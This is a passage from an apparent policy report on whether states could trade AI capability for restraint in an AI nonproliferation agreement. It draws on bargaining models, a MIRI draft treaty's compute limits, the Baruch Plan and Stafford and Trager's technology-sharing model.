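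If the cost of restraint falls at the rate *g*, a follower will sign a permanent agreement when *b*/*r* is at least (*i* + *d*)/(*i* + *g*). Even a slow fall in the cost greatly reduces the required multiple. If the benefit halves each year and the cost of restraint falls by 20% a year, the multiple drops from 15 to less than 3. If the benefit instead falls 50-fold each year, the same fall in cost lowers the multiple from 79 to about 15.

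A falling burden of restraint does much less to keep a follower in the agreement. If the benefit starts at 20 times the burden, the follower stays for 6.4 years instead of 4.3 in the halving case, and for ten months instead of nine in the 50-fold case. The follower stays indefinitely only if the burden falls at least as fast as the benefit shrinks.

Whether that happens depends on why the follower might want the forbidden system. The cost of restraint is roughly what the system would be worth to the follower beyond what permitted AI can do, minus the cost of building and running it. Suppose a state wants AI for its hospitals. The system's extra value to it would be 12 a year, and building and running the system would cost 10, so restraint costs the state 2. A year later, permitted models can do most of the same work, so the extra value is only 3, while the cost of building and running the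 system has fallen fivefold, to 2. Restraint now costs 1. The cost of restraint has therefore fallen as fast as a benefit that halves each year, but more slowly than one that falls fivefold.

A state that wants the system for its army might still value it at 12, because its rivals have improved too. With the same fall in building costs, it would now give up 10 by holding back, five times as much as a year earlier. So the objection is a good one for states that want AI mainly for civilian services, but for states that want it for security, cheaper AI makes the offered capability worth less and restraint a greater sacrifice.

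Forbidding only the dangerous part is also hard. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That is less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs above 10^22 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

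Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university lab's.

The draft permits and encourages specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, and its technical body could authorise larger training runs for uses it considers safe. A follower that would never have trained its own large models might therefore give up little, but one with an AI industry would have to stop making products of a kind its companies may already sell.

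### If the agreement slows the decline

An agreement that restricts AI research could make the benefit it offers last longer. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods, better chip manufacturing and more efficient AI chips, and its commentary says the ban would also need to cover better methods of running models.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall in prices to better methods. Without it, a 5- to 10-fold yearly decline would slow to 1.7- to 3.3-fold, and the benefit needed to sign forever would drop from 33–47 times the cost to 11–25 times. If hardware also stopped getting cheaper, the benefit needed would be 4–18 times the cost. The remaining decline would come largely from competition between sellers, which cannot keep prices below the cost of computation for long.

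This calculation assumes the ban works completely and immediately. Scher and colleagues expect some progress may be impossible to stop, and note that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue an alternative kind of AI unnoticed. But even an imperfect ban would help the leader's offer keep its value.

It would also change the value of waiting. If nobody is allowed to train a stronger open-weight model, a capability that only closed models have could remain scarce for decades. Access worth 100 a year would then be worth up to 2,000 today instead of 33, and a follower would have good reason to accept restraint that costs 100.

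But the draft doesn't offer that access. It gives members no right to use models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. Everyone could keep using existing open-weight models, because Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop them.

Members would be allowed to own large numbers of AI chips. Outsiders would normally be unable to buy chips or chipmaking equipment, and members could also cut them off from cloud computing and AI services. The commentary calls the right to possess and make chips "a positive incentive to join". This benefit need not shrink as AI gets cheaper, since a chip that can do more useful work is worth more to its owner. However, it depends on making it worse to stay outside, which Dennis and colleagues classify as coercion, and it lasts only as long as members can keep chips away from outsiders.

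A departing state would also have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable, during the twelve months' notice. If it then tried to develop superintelligence, members could still respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. In the model, the loss of equipment adds to *P*, and the continuing threat reduces what the follower saves by leaving.

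If all the important states joined, these terms might keep them in for a long time without any lasting benefit from the leader. They would work less well on a follower that has few AI chips to lose. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

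Growing stocks of chips could still strain the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause that benefits two rivals. As each adds computing power during the pause, a secret programme could reach the halted frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. Deterring such a programme takes more and more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of cooperation.

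In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months and voluntary cooperation holds until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and are not forecasts. But growing computing power could undermine cooperation even if the benefits of membership never declined. The MIRI draft would partly address this by letting its founding members, the United States and China, cap the yearly production of AI chips.

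### When some states stay out

Even if the United States and China both halted, developers elsewhere would keep cutting costs and might catch up in the couple of years that Scher and colleagues estimated. Gan argues that outsiders might take longer than their initial lag suggests, because they learn partly by copying the leader and would soon have little left to copy once the leader stopped. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from copying, and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan took both the six and the twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them, so the twelve months are an assumption. Whatever the delay, a single outsider that catches up and publishes its model would end the scarcity for everyone, including members.

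Which states stay out probably matters more than how many. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. A coalition that controlled both could keep most new chips from outsiders. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a rival with its own growing chip industry and some experience of smuggling chips. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably already reached China illegally.

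Progress outside the agreement would also make restraint more burdensome for members. If methods continue to improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster that can train a given model will shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years to keep the same capability out of reach. Members would have to either tighten the limit and accept inspection of ever smaller computers, which would raise *r* while *b* was still falling, or let the limit become less effective.

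Suppose a partial agreement did slow the decline, so that the benefit halved each year for two years before outsiders caught up and the decline returned to fivefold a year. A benefit that started at 20 times the cost of restraint would be five times the cost after two years and equal to it after three, when the follower would leave. With a fivefold decline from the beginning, the follower would have left after 1.9 years, so two years of restrictions on research would have kept it in the agreement for about one year longer.

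## Shifting power and the promises neither side can guarantee

The arithmetic above assumed that the leader always delivers what it promised and that only the follower might abandon the agreement. But either state may grow stronger or weaker during a long agreement, and one that grows stronger will want better terms than it first accepted. Political scientists worked out the consequences mainly to explain why wars start, but their reasoning also fits nonproliferation bargains, where both sides could gain from a deal that nobody can enforce.

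### Why a rising state cannot promise moderation

War is hard to explain because it destroys part of what the two sides want, which means some peaceful division would leave both better off. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon described several reasons why states may still fail to agree on one. One reason leads to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still has the advantage. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) restates Fearon's model and then generalises it.

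Two states are dividing a territory. In each round the declining state offers the rising one a share, and the rising state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole territory, but the war destroys a fraction *w* of its value. The rising state would win with probability *p* in the first round, and with the higher probability *p* + Δ in every later round.

After the shift, the rising state will accept nothing less than (*p* + Δ)(1 − *w*), which is what it could expect from a war. It might sincerely offer to settle for less to avoid being attacked now, but once it is stronger it will do better by demanding the full amount, and no court can hold it to its offer. The declining state can foresee this, so if it cares about the future nearly as much as the present, it attacks at once whenever Δ(1 − *w*) is greater than *w*. If a war would destroy a tenth of the territory's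 value, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough. If it would destroy three tenths, the rise has to be about 43 points.

The two states fail to agree even though neither has made a mistake and each knows exactly what the other wants and how strong it will be.

### How fast is too fast

Powell shows that the same mechanism explains several other failures, including civil wars and coups. Two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in each period, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can act alone, using some form of power to secure a payoff, but this wastes part of the benefit. In a nonproliferation bargain, the follower could act alone by leaving the agreement and building, and the leader could try to stop the follower through sanctions or sabotage.

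Let *δ* be the discount factor, the weight a state gives today to a benefit it will receive one period later. A factor of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 5%. The whole stream of benefits is then worth *B* = 1/(1 − *δ*). Let *M*₁ be what the rising state can secure now by acting alone, *M*₁′ what it will be able to secure next period, and *M*₂ what the other state can secure now.

To keep the other state from acting, the rising state can give it the whole of this period's benefit. It can also promise a share of the future, but only what would be left after taking the *M*₁′ that it will then be able to secure. Its best credible offer is therefore 1 + *δ*(*B* − *M*₁′). If that is less than *M*₂, the other state acts now. Rearranged, agreement fails when

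*δM*₁′ − *M*₁ > *B* − (*M*₁ + *M*₂)

The left side is the gain, from one period to the next, in what the rising state can secure alone, and the right side is what the two states save by agreeing. Agreement fails when this gain exceeds the savings.

Suppose *δ* is 0.95, so the whole stream is worth 20. A leader could secure 12 by acting alone and a follower could secure 5, so agreement saves 3. If the follower could secure 8 next year, the shift is 2.6, which is less than the saving, and the two can still agree. If it could secure 9, the shift is 3.55, which is more than the saving. The most the follower can credibly offer the leader is worth 11.45, so the leader does better by acting now.

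If the follower instead rose from 5 to 9 over four years, while the leader's fallback fell by the same amount, the yearly shift would never exceed 0.7. A bargain can therefore survive a large change in power if the change is slow enough for the two sides to adjust the terms. This is a worry for AI because Zhu found that prices fell mostly in jumps when new models arrived. A sudden release that also made the forbidden systems easier to build would do more damage to the bargain than the same progress spread over several years.

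The concession itself can also cause the shift in power. Powell applies the condition to bargaining over things that affect future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Conceding such things leaves the other side better placed to demand more. Chips and advanced models have this effect if the recipient can use them to develop its own AI. A leader that offers them generously may therefore face a stronger opponent at the next negotiation.

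Powell also describes a different route to conflict, in which a state may fight if deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. A leader that has to keep compensating and monitoring a follower could make the same comparison. Gan finds that monitoring gets more burdensome as computing power grows, which makes the comparison more likely to favour confrontation.

### Long horizons and hard bargaining

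A common answer to these problems is that states have reason to keep their agreements if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but argues that it addresses only the second of two problems. States must first choose among many possible agreements, and they disagree about which is best. They must then keep the one they chose.

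Fearon models the second phase as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side would gain by cheating once but both would suffer if both cheated. The threat of retaliation can keep both from cheating. For example, one state leaves another's spy satellites alone because it doesn't want to lose its own. The threat works only if both states care enough about later rounds. But the more they care, the more the terms matter to them, so they may delay agreement by holding out for better ones.

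A permanent promise makes this incentive especially strong. At a 5% discount rate, an improvement in the terms worth 1 a year is worth 20 today if the agreement lasts forever, but only about 4.3 if it lasts five years. If a government loses 5 by holding out for a year, it should hold out for the improvement if the agreement is permanent, but not if it lasts five years. An impatient government would sign sooner, but its impatience also makes it less likely to keep the promise.

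If the leader offers a model that will soon be free, a follower that holds out loses only a few months of early use, and its own ability to build may improve in the meantime. The leader's power to retaliate also weakens after the agreement takes effect. It can threaten to withdraw access if the follower breaks its promise, but the threat will not deter the follower once it can download an equivalent model.

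### Paying a state not to build

The follower's side of the problem is sharpest in nuclear diplomacy. If a state receives concessions for not building a bomb, why doesn't it take them and build one anyway? In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), the American political scientist William Spaniel recalls that he set out in 2009 to show that such deals were bound to fail, but found from his model that they could succeed.

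*Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), published on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes an early version of the model. A state that could build nuclear weapons has a dispute with a rival about something else. In each period, the rival can offer the state a better share of what they are disputing. The state can accept and hold back, or it can pay the cost of building. The rival can also attack to prevent it from building. For simplicity, this version rules out secret weapons programmes.

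A deal can last because building is expensive. Suppose the two states are disputing benefits worth 100 a year. The potential builder would get 30 without nuclear weapons and 50 with them, and building would cost 200 once, which at 5% is equivalent to 10 a year. Building would therefore leave it with the equivalent of 40 a year. If the rival gives it slightly more than 40, it prefers to hold back. The rival keeps nearly 60, when it would have kept 50 against a nuclear-armed opponent. (These figures are invented, but the logic is Spaniel's.)

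Cheating isn't worthwhile for the builder, because it would bear the cost of the weapons to gain a share barely larger than the one it already gets. However, the payments deter cheating only if they continue, because a rival that handed over several years' worth in advance would have nothing left to withhold.

Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a teaching page on which Spaniel summarises his results, gives two cases in which a state will not build even if it is offered nothing. In one, its rival can credibly threaten war. In the other, building costs too much, as it would in the example if the cost were 500, equivalent to 25 a year, for a gain of 20 a year. Only a state that can credibly threaten to build gets concessions.

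Spaniel (2016) concludes that potential builders sometimes benefit when their own nuclear options become more expensive, according to the abstract of *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk with the same title as the later book. Cheaper building strengthens a potential builder's threat, but if building is too cheap, the rival has to concede almost as much as it would lose to a nuclear-armed opponent, so it has little reason to make a deal and more reason to attack.

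Spaniel gives two main reasons why states build despite such deals. First, a rival may offer too little because it is uncertain whether the other state can build or has already started. Second, and more important here, a state that expects to lose the ability to build knows that its rival will stop making concessions once the threat has gone.

In the example, suppose this is the last year in which the state can build. Building would bring it 50 a year for ever at a cost of 200, for a net value of 800. The rival could give it the entire 100 this year, but from next year would have no reason to give more than 30. That offer is worth about 670, so the state builds. Both would be better off if the rival gave the state 41 a year for ever, but the rival can't credibly promise that.

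### If catching up gets cheaper

In the AI case, a system above the agreed limit takes the place of the bomb, and a follower and a leader take the place of the two states. The follower's ability to build such a system is growing, so it has no reason to fear that the leader will stop providing benefits because the follower can no longer threaten to build one. The problem is that the AI capability the leader provides loses value over time.

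Suppose that building costs 200 at first and that this cost falls by a factor of three each year, about the rate at which better methods have cut the cost of training. A forbidden system would again be worth 20 a year to the follower. At first the follower would not build even without an agreement, because waiting a year saves it far more than 20. By the third year, waiting another year saves less than 20, so the leader has to start compensating the follower for not building.

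The leader offers access to a fixed capability that is worth 100 in the first year and, in each later year, a fifth of what it was worth the year before. This rate of decline is at the slow end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

| Year | Cost of building | Payment needed for the follower to wait another year | Value of the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 67 | 0 | 20 |
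| 3 | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 18 | 0.2 |

The leader gives the follower a lot in total, but nearly all the value arrives in the first two years, when the follower would have waited anyway. In the third year the access is worth slightly less than the follower needs to keep waiting, and in the fourth the follower needs 15 and gets less than 1.

A payment that keeps its value would solve only part of the problem. As the payment needed to secure restraint approaches 20, the leader has to give up almost everything the follower could gain by building, so the agreement saves the leader very little. Powell's condition suggests that a leader that expects the follower to become much stronger next year may prefer to cut off its supply of chips or sabotage its data centres this year. The follower would therefore have some reason to welcome limits that kept building expensive, provided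 the leader kept paying. But it would be hard to persuade the follower's government of this if it suspected that the leader simply wanted to hold it back.

### If the leader pulls away

Falling costs do not guarantee that a follower catches up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a second RAND report by the same economist, examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) would fade and when it would grow until rivals could no longer compete. AGI here means AI that can perform all the tasks people can. The report models two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and quantity of hardware.

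In the simplest case, with plenty of hardware and investment that responds quickly, four rates determine whether the gap between leader and follower closes. A lead in technology grows or shrinks by itself at a rate *λₓ*, which is negative if knowledge spreads to the follower. A lead in the use of AI grows or shrinks by itself at a rate *λ_z*. Wider use improves the technology at a rate *β*, and better technology widens its use at a rate *ρ*. The gap closes only if *λₓ* + *λ_z* is negative and *λₓλ_z* is greater than *βρ*.

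If both leads shrink at a rate of 0.2, for example, the product of the two rates is 0.04. When *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the feedback between use and technology is 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the follower catches up. When both are 0.3, the feedback is 0.09, and the leader pulls away even though knowledge keeps leaking to the follower.

Scarce hardware does not necessarily help the follower either. A richer leader can invest more in chips and data centres, use AI more widely as a result, and learn from that use. If the leader's economy were a hundred times the size of the follower's and it invested a tenth of its output in hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output each year.

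Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap grew more slowly, and the leader ended about 30% richer on average.

These shares are weak evidence of how likely each outcome is, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. They depend heavily on the range chosen for *λₓ*. It was drawn uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so the leader's technological lead reinforced itself in about five of every eight simulations. In those cases, no follower can catch up if hardware is plentiful, because *λₓλ_z* is negative. Only 82 of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap did so without this self-reinforcement.

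The upper end of the range combines estimates of how much AI might accelerate AI research with an assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of that acceleration. The report also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that the leader can deploy it reliably. Because the report models only two blocs, it can represent a third country that gives its AI models away only as faster diffusion.

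If the leader pulls away, the problem for a nonproliferation bargain reverses. The access the leader offers stays valuable because the follower cannot get anything comparable elsewhere. But the follower is losing the ability to build a system that could threaten the leader, so the leader is losing its reason to provide access. Spaniel expects a state in the follower's position to build while it still can.

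The follower's bargaining power would then be greatest at the start. Sytsma tested strong measures, such as restricting access to computing power and supply chains, that a follower might take against a leader already five times as rich. These measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of cases with it. Both figures may overstate what a small follower could achieve, because it could hardly restrict a leader's supplies. A follower that expected to fall behind in this way would be unwise to accept a promise of generous payments ten years later.

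### What decides the direction

Much depends on whether advances reach the follower faster than the leader can build on them. Evidence on prices and open-weight models suggests that followers catch up quickly, at least on capabilities that already exist. But that evidence comes from a market where developers publish strong models. If they stopped publishing them while AI took over more of the leader's research, the recent four-month lag would be a poor guide to future lags.

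The leader's reason to trade capability for restraint also depends on what it fears. If it fears a rival army, it needs to stay ahead of that army, so an ever larger lead would remove its reason to trade. If it fears a model that can help someone make a pathogen, it is worried about a fixed level of capability, which the follower could reach even while falling further behind. The follower's threat would then remain whether the gap grew or shrank, and the leader would still have a reason to trade, though cheap models would still reduce the value of the older capabilities it offered.

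Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI has no obvious level at which its strategic value would stop rising. A state that can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from a larger arsenal, so a latecomer can eventually build enough. Without such a limit in AI, a follower cannot count on ever being in a position to insist on AI capability in return for its restraint.

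A leader and a follower may also disagree about how power is shifting, and this alone could prevent a deal. Suppose the follower's threat to build will be worth 100 once it can carry it out, and nothing until then. At a 5% discount rate, a leader who thinks that will take twenty years will value the threat at about 38 today, while a follower who thinks it will take four years will ask for about 82. Even if both bargain in good faith, they won't find a price they both accept.

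### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in roughly this way in 1946. Only the United States then had atomic bombs, and several of its officials wanted to trade that monopoly for international control. In September 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, proposed that the Soviet Union refrain from atomic development. In return, the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. Stimson's idea resembled the bargain some now propose for AI, but Zaidi and Dafoe judge it badly thought out, with no safeguards or punishments.

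In March 1946, a State Department committee whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer produced a more detailed plan. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous facility, while the United States handed over its bombs and plants in stages. The authority would spread its facilities across several countries, which the plan did not name, to keep a balance between states if the arrangement collapsed. The planners hoped this would ease any state's fear that joining would leave it insecure after a collapse, which is much like the fear that makes a state build while it can.

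Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to represent the United States, presented a harsher version to the UN in June. It removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, so that no great power could block the punishment of a violation. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what it wanted and then abandon the process, having given up little.

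Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected at the time that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium and thorium supplies. The plan asked it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. In Spaniel's terms, the Soviet Union would have weakened its threat in exchange for a promise of later disarmament.

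Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counterproposal a few days later that reversed the order. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to give up its advantage before it had much assurance about Soviet behaviour, and it found the terms unacceptable. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

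American officials and scientists disagreed about how soon the United States would lose the atomic monopoly it was offering to give up. Some scientists expected to lose it soon. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed wartime research, advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said twenty years, because he believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium. Truman listened to Groves. Many officials therefore saw no urgent need to compromise, and Baruch's team preferred no deal to one that would end the American lead.

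Stalin fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and believed he could catch up, so both governments had reason to hold out. Fearon argues that his account of hard bargaining may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than theories concerned only with cheating.

However, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have made agreement unlikely. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin considered vital, and he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil in any case. American planners wanted the bomb because their shrinking army could not defend Europe without it. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the exposure of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 damaged American support for a deal. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

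Confusion made matters worse. The March plan relied on a method of making reactor fuel hard to use in a bomb, but the method proved unworkable. Secrecy was so tight that one group of American war planners assumed they had 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have rescued the negotiations. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position or two powers of roughly equal strength.

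The plan's failure had many sufficient causes, so the case cannot show that shifting power alone would have defeated it. It does show how much a leading state's estimate of its lead can affect what it offers. Groves's estimate implied that the American monopoly would last until about 1965, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch presented his plan.

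## A formal model of technology sharing between a leader and a follower

A follower paid to hold back needs to keep its threat to build, because, as in Spaniel's model, the payments stop once the threat is gone. Payment in technology might preserve the threat, since a follower that receives part of every advance does not fall further behind. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, set out when such a deal would hold. The follower gives up one powerful technology, and the leader shares related discoveries in return. They interpret the nuclear treaty the same way. The paper is a working draft, still dated July 2022 in GovAI's list of publications, *International institutions and agreements*.

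### The race

Two states accumulate discoveries in one branch of AI, where each discovery builds on the one before. The leader starts *G* discoveries ahead. In every period each state chooses whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1, the unit for all other payoffs. Research produces a discovery with probability *ν*. It also causes an accident with probability *φ*, and each accident lowers both states' payoffs by *λ*, whoever caused it. Accidents include machine malfunctions, misuse by criminals and damage to the balance between states.

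The race ends when one state reaches transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation completely. Neither state knows how many discoveries away TAI is. Each new discovery at the frontier has probability *θ* of producing it. A follower cannot win by rediscovering what the leader already knows, so it has to catch up before it has any chance of winning.

At the end of each period, whichever state is ahead can share as many of the discoveries the other lacks as it likes. The follower can use them without risking an accident, because the leader has already found out what goes wrong.

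A discovery yields *α* per period forever. A state that has it alone gets the whole amount, and if both have it, each gets *α*/2. Sharing a discovery therefore moves *α*/2 per period from the leader to the follower. The first state to reach TAI receives *τ* in every later period, and the other loses *κ*. Both states discount the next period by the factor *δ*.

### The agreement

Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares one older discovery with the follower, so the gap stays at *G*. The follower does no research. If the leader withholds a discovery or the follower starts research, the deal ends and the race resumes for good. The one exception is that the leader shares nothing more once it makes the last discovery and reaches TAI.

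The leader becomes certain that it will get there first, and the follower receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only one of them is trying out new designs.

Whether the two states would make this deal depends heavily on *α*, the value of ordinary discoveries. If *α* is low, a follower that is far enough behind gives up research without being offered anything. If it is higher, the follower does research no matter how far behind it is. The leader might still share with a distant follower if accidents were harmful enough, simply to stop it from causing more.

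Otherwise the leader will share only with a follower close enough to overtake it, but a follower that is very close would rather race, so a deal is possible only at intermediate gaps. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If ordinary discoveries are more valuable still, no deal is possible at any gap.

### A worked case

Stafford and Trager illustrate the effect with a discount factor of 0.95, a discovery probability of 0.4 and a threshold probability of 0.1. The expected accident loss from a period of research is 0.25, each discovery is worth 0.9 a period, the prize for winning is 1 and the loss from coming second is 4. With these values, the deal holds when the gap is 2. The follower defects when the gap is 1, and the leader defects when it is 3 or more.

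The values behind this pattern, recalculated for this report from the published assumptions, show narrow margins. They exclude the discoveries each state already has.

| Gap | Follower keeps the deal | Follower races | Leader shares | Leader withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 |

A shared discovery gives the follower 0.45 a period forever, starting next period, which is worth 8.55 today. If the follower loses the race, it loses 4 a period, or 76 today. When the leader makes a discovery, the follower has a 90% chance of gaining 8.55 and a 10% chance of losing 76. The expected gain and loss almost cancel out, but the leader's accidents leave the follower with a small expected loss from the deal. The follower still accepts when it is two discoveries behind, because racing would be worse. When it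 is only one behind, it has a good enough chance of winning to prefer the race.

After each discovery, the leader decides whether to share it. Sharing lowers the leader's payoff by 8.55 but preserves a deal it values highly. Withholding avoids that loss and lets the leader start the race one step further ahead. At a gap of 2, the leader prefers to share, but only by a margin of less than 1 in a total payoff of nearly 27. At a gap of 3, it withholds because the race looks safe enough to risk.

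The leader keeps its promise because it is afraid of losing. If the loss from coming second drops from 4 to 1, the follower will accept the deal at any gap, since it has less to gain by racing, but the leader will not share, whatever the gap. At a gap of 1, withholding is then worth 27.9 to the leader instead of 23.7, which is more than the 26.8 it gets by sharing. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation possible, even though they are also a reason to race.

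Raising the stakes doesn't always help. Using proofs and numerical computation, Stafford and Trager found that the effect also requires frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one of them is decisive, and a middling value for ordinary discoveries. Other parameter values give a wider range of workable gaps than the single gap in this example.

### Why cash can unravel

Instead of sharing discoveries, the leader could pay the follower not to do research. The follower would then fall one step further behind with every discovery the leader made, and the leader would have less and less reason to pay.

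Suppose the follower would give up the race if it were ten discoveries behind. Once the gap reaches ten, the leader can stop sharing technology without consequence. The follower knows this, so it starts racing at nine, while it still has some chance. Expecting that, the leader stops sharing at eight. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first period, so the two states never make the deal. A single large transfer at the start fails too, because it leaves the leader with nothing to withhold.

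Under a sharing deal the gap never grows, so the follower can always go back to racing, and the leader always has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works and cash fails when discoveries come quickly but TAI is probably a long way off. Rapid discoveries let the follower predict fairly accurately when the payments will stop. If discoveries are rare, even a leader one step away from stopping may keep paying for so long that the follower doesn't want to leave. In some other cases, only cash works.

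### When one side cannot see the other

In the basic model, each state observes all of the other's actions. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions. In each, one state cannot observe the other's actions at all.

In the extension on hidden research, the follower can work in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. The follower may reach TAI first if its research goes well, and the shared discoveries keep it from falling behind if the research goes badly. It has to leave its secret discoveries unused, because using them widely would reveal the research. An accident would also reveal it. For some parameter values the follower does better by cheating, and a leader that foresees this will not share. But the deal can hold without inspection if TAI is probably many periods away, or if accidents are likely or damaging, because the follower would then expect to lose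 more from secret research than it gained.

In the extension on hidden discoveries, the follower cannot see when the leader discovers something, so the leader hands over one discovery every *K* periods. If bad luck keeps the leader from making progress for long enough, it will have nothing left to share. The follower cannot distinguish this from cheating, so the deal collapses. The deal is still worth making when the probability and value of discoveries are both moderate and TAI is unlikely to come soon.

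The hidden-discoveries case seems close to how AI companies work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competition between AI firms, assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others and earn profits only after a deployment lag. Stafford and Trager argue that hidden progress should matter less to a follower than it might seem, because a leader cannot profit much from a discovery without revealing it, and a follower that has accepted the deal has already conceded TAI. This argument is reasonable for commercial products but less convincing for military or research uses, which a leader could exploit without selling anything.

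Neither extension covers the case where both states are unable to monitor each other, although rival governments would probably start in that position. The results still show that perfect monitoring isn't always necessary.

### When old discoveries are free anyway

In the model, a follower can get the leader's discoveries only if the leader shares them or the follower rediscovers them through its own research. Stafford and Trager accept that AI innovations have spread quickly across borders, but point out that states can slow the spread with export controls and limits on academic collaboration. They also note that sanctions against the spread of a technology would preserve its value as something to trade. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, so the assumption that discoveries don't spread in other ways now needs testing.

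The calculation below is this report's own extension of the worked case, not Stafford and Trager's. Suppose other developers publish equivalents of the leader's older discoveries, so that the follower is never more than two discoveries behind, whatever it has agreed to. At a gap of 2, the deal gives the follower one older discovery for each new one the leader makes. The follower would receive the same discovery at the same moment without the deal, so the leader's sharing is worth nothing to it, and a threat to stop sharing gives the leader no leverage.

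Racing also becomes more attractive, because a follower with a run of bad luck can no longer drop far behind. For a follower two discoveries behind, the value of racing rises from −4.7 to 6.9, while the value of keeping the promise stays at −2.4, so the follower races.

If free release runs further behind the leader, the deal can work again.

| Furthest behind that free release lets the follower fall | Gaps at which the deal holds |
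|---|---|
| 2 discoveries | None |
| 3 discoveries | None |
| 4 discoveries | 3 |
| 5 discoveries | 2, 3 and 4 |
| No free release | 2 |

In every case where the deal holds, the leader shares something newer than the follower could get without the deal. The range is wider at five discoveries because the leader expects to lose exclusive use of its older discoveries soon anyway. It therefore gives up less by sharing them and becomes willing to deal with a follower that is further behind.

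At 0.4 discoveries a period, it takes an average of ten periods to make four. The model doesn't specify how long a period is. If it is a year, free equivalents would have to arrive about ten years after the leader's discoveries for the deal to work. If it is a month, they would have to arrive about ten months after, and the discount factor would imply a very impatient government that values a benefit a year away at only 54% of the same benefit today. A four-month lag is too short whether a period is a month or a year.

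The exact thresholds depend on one set of invented payoffs, and technology does not leak at a fixed number of discoveries. Gan instead models leakage as closing 10.6% of the remaining capability gap each month, a rate fitted to an assumed scenario. If the leader made no further progress, leakage alone would halve the gap in about six and a half months. Leakage is fastest when the gap is wide, so a follower that is far behind would gain the most without a deal and would value an offer of old discoveries least.

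Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date. If equivalent research is being freely released, that date would have to be recent enough to include work with no public equivalent yet. For example, if public equivalents appear after four months, sharing research at three months gives the follower one month of early use of each advance, while sharing it at six months gives the follower no early use.

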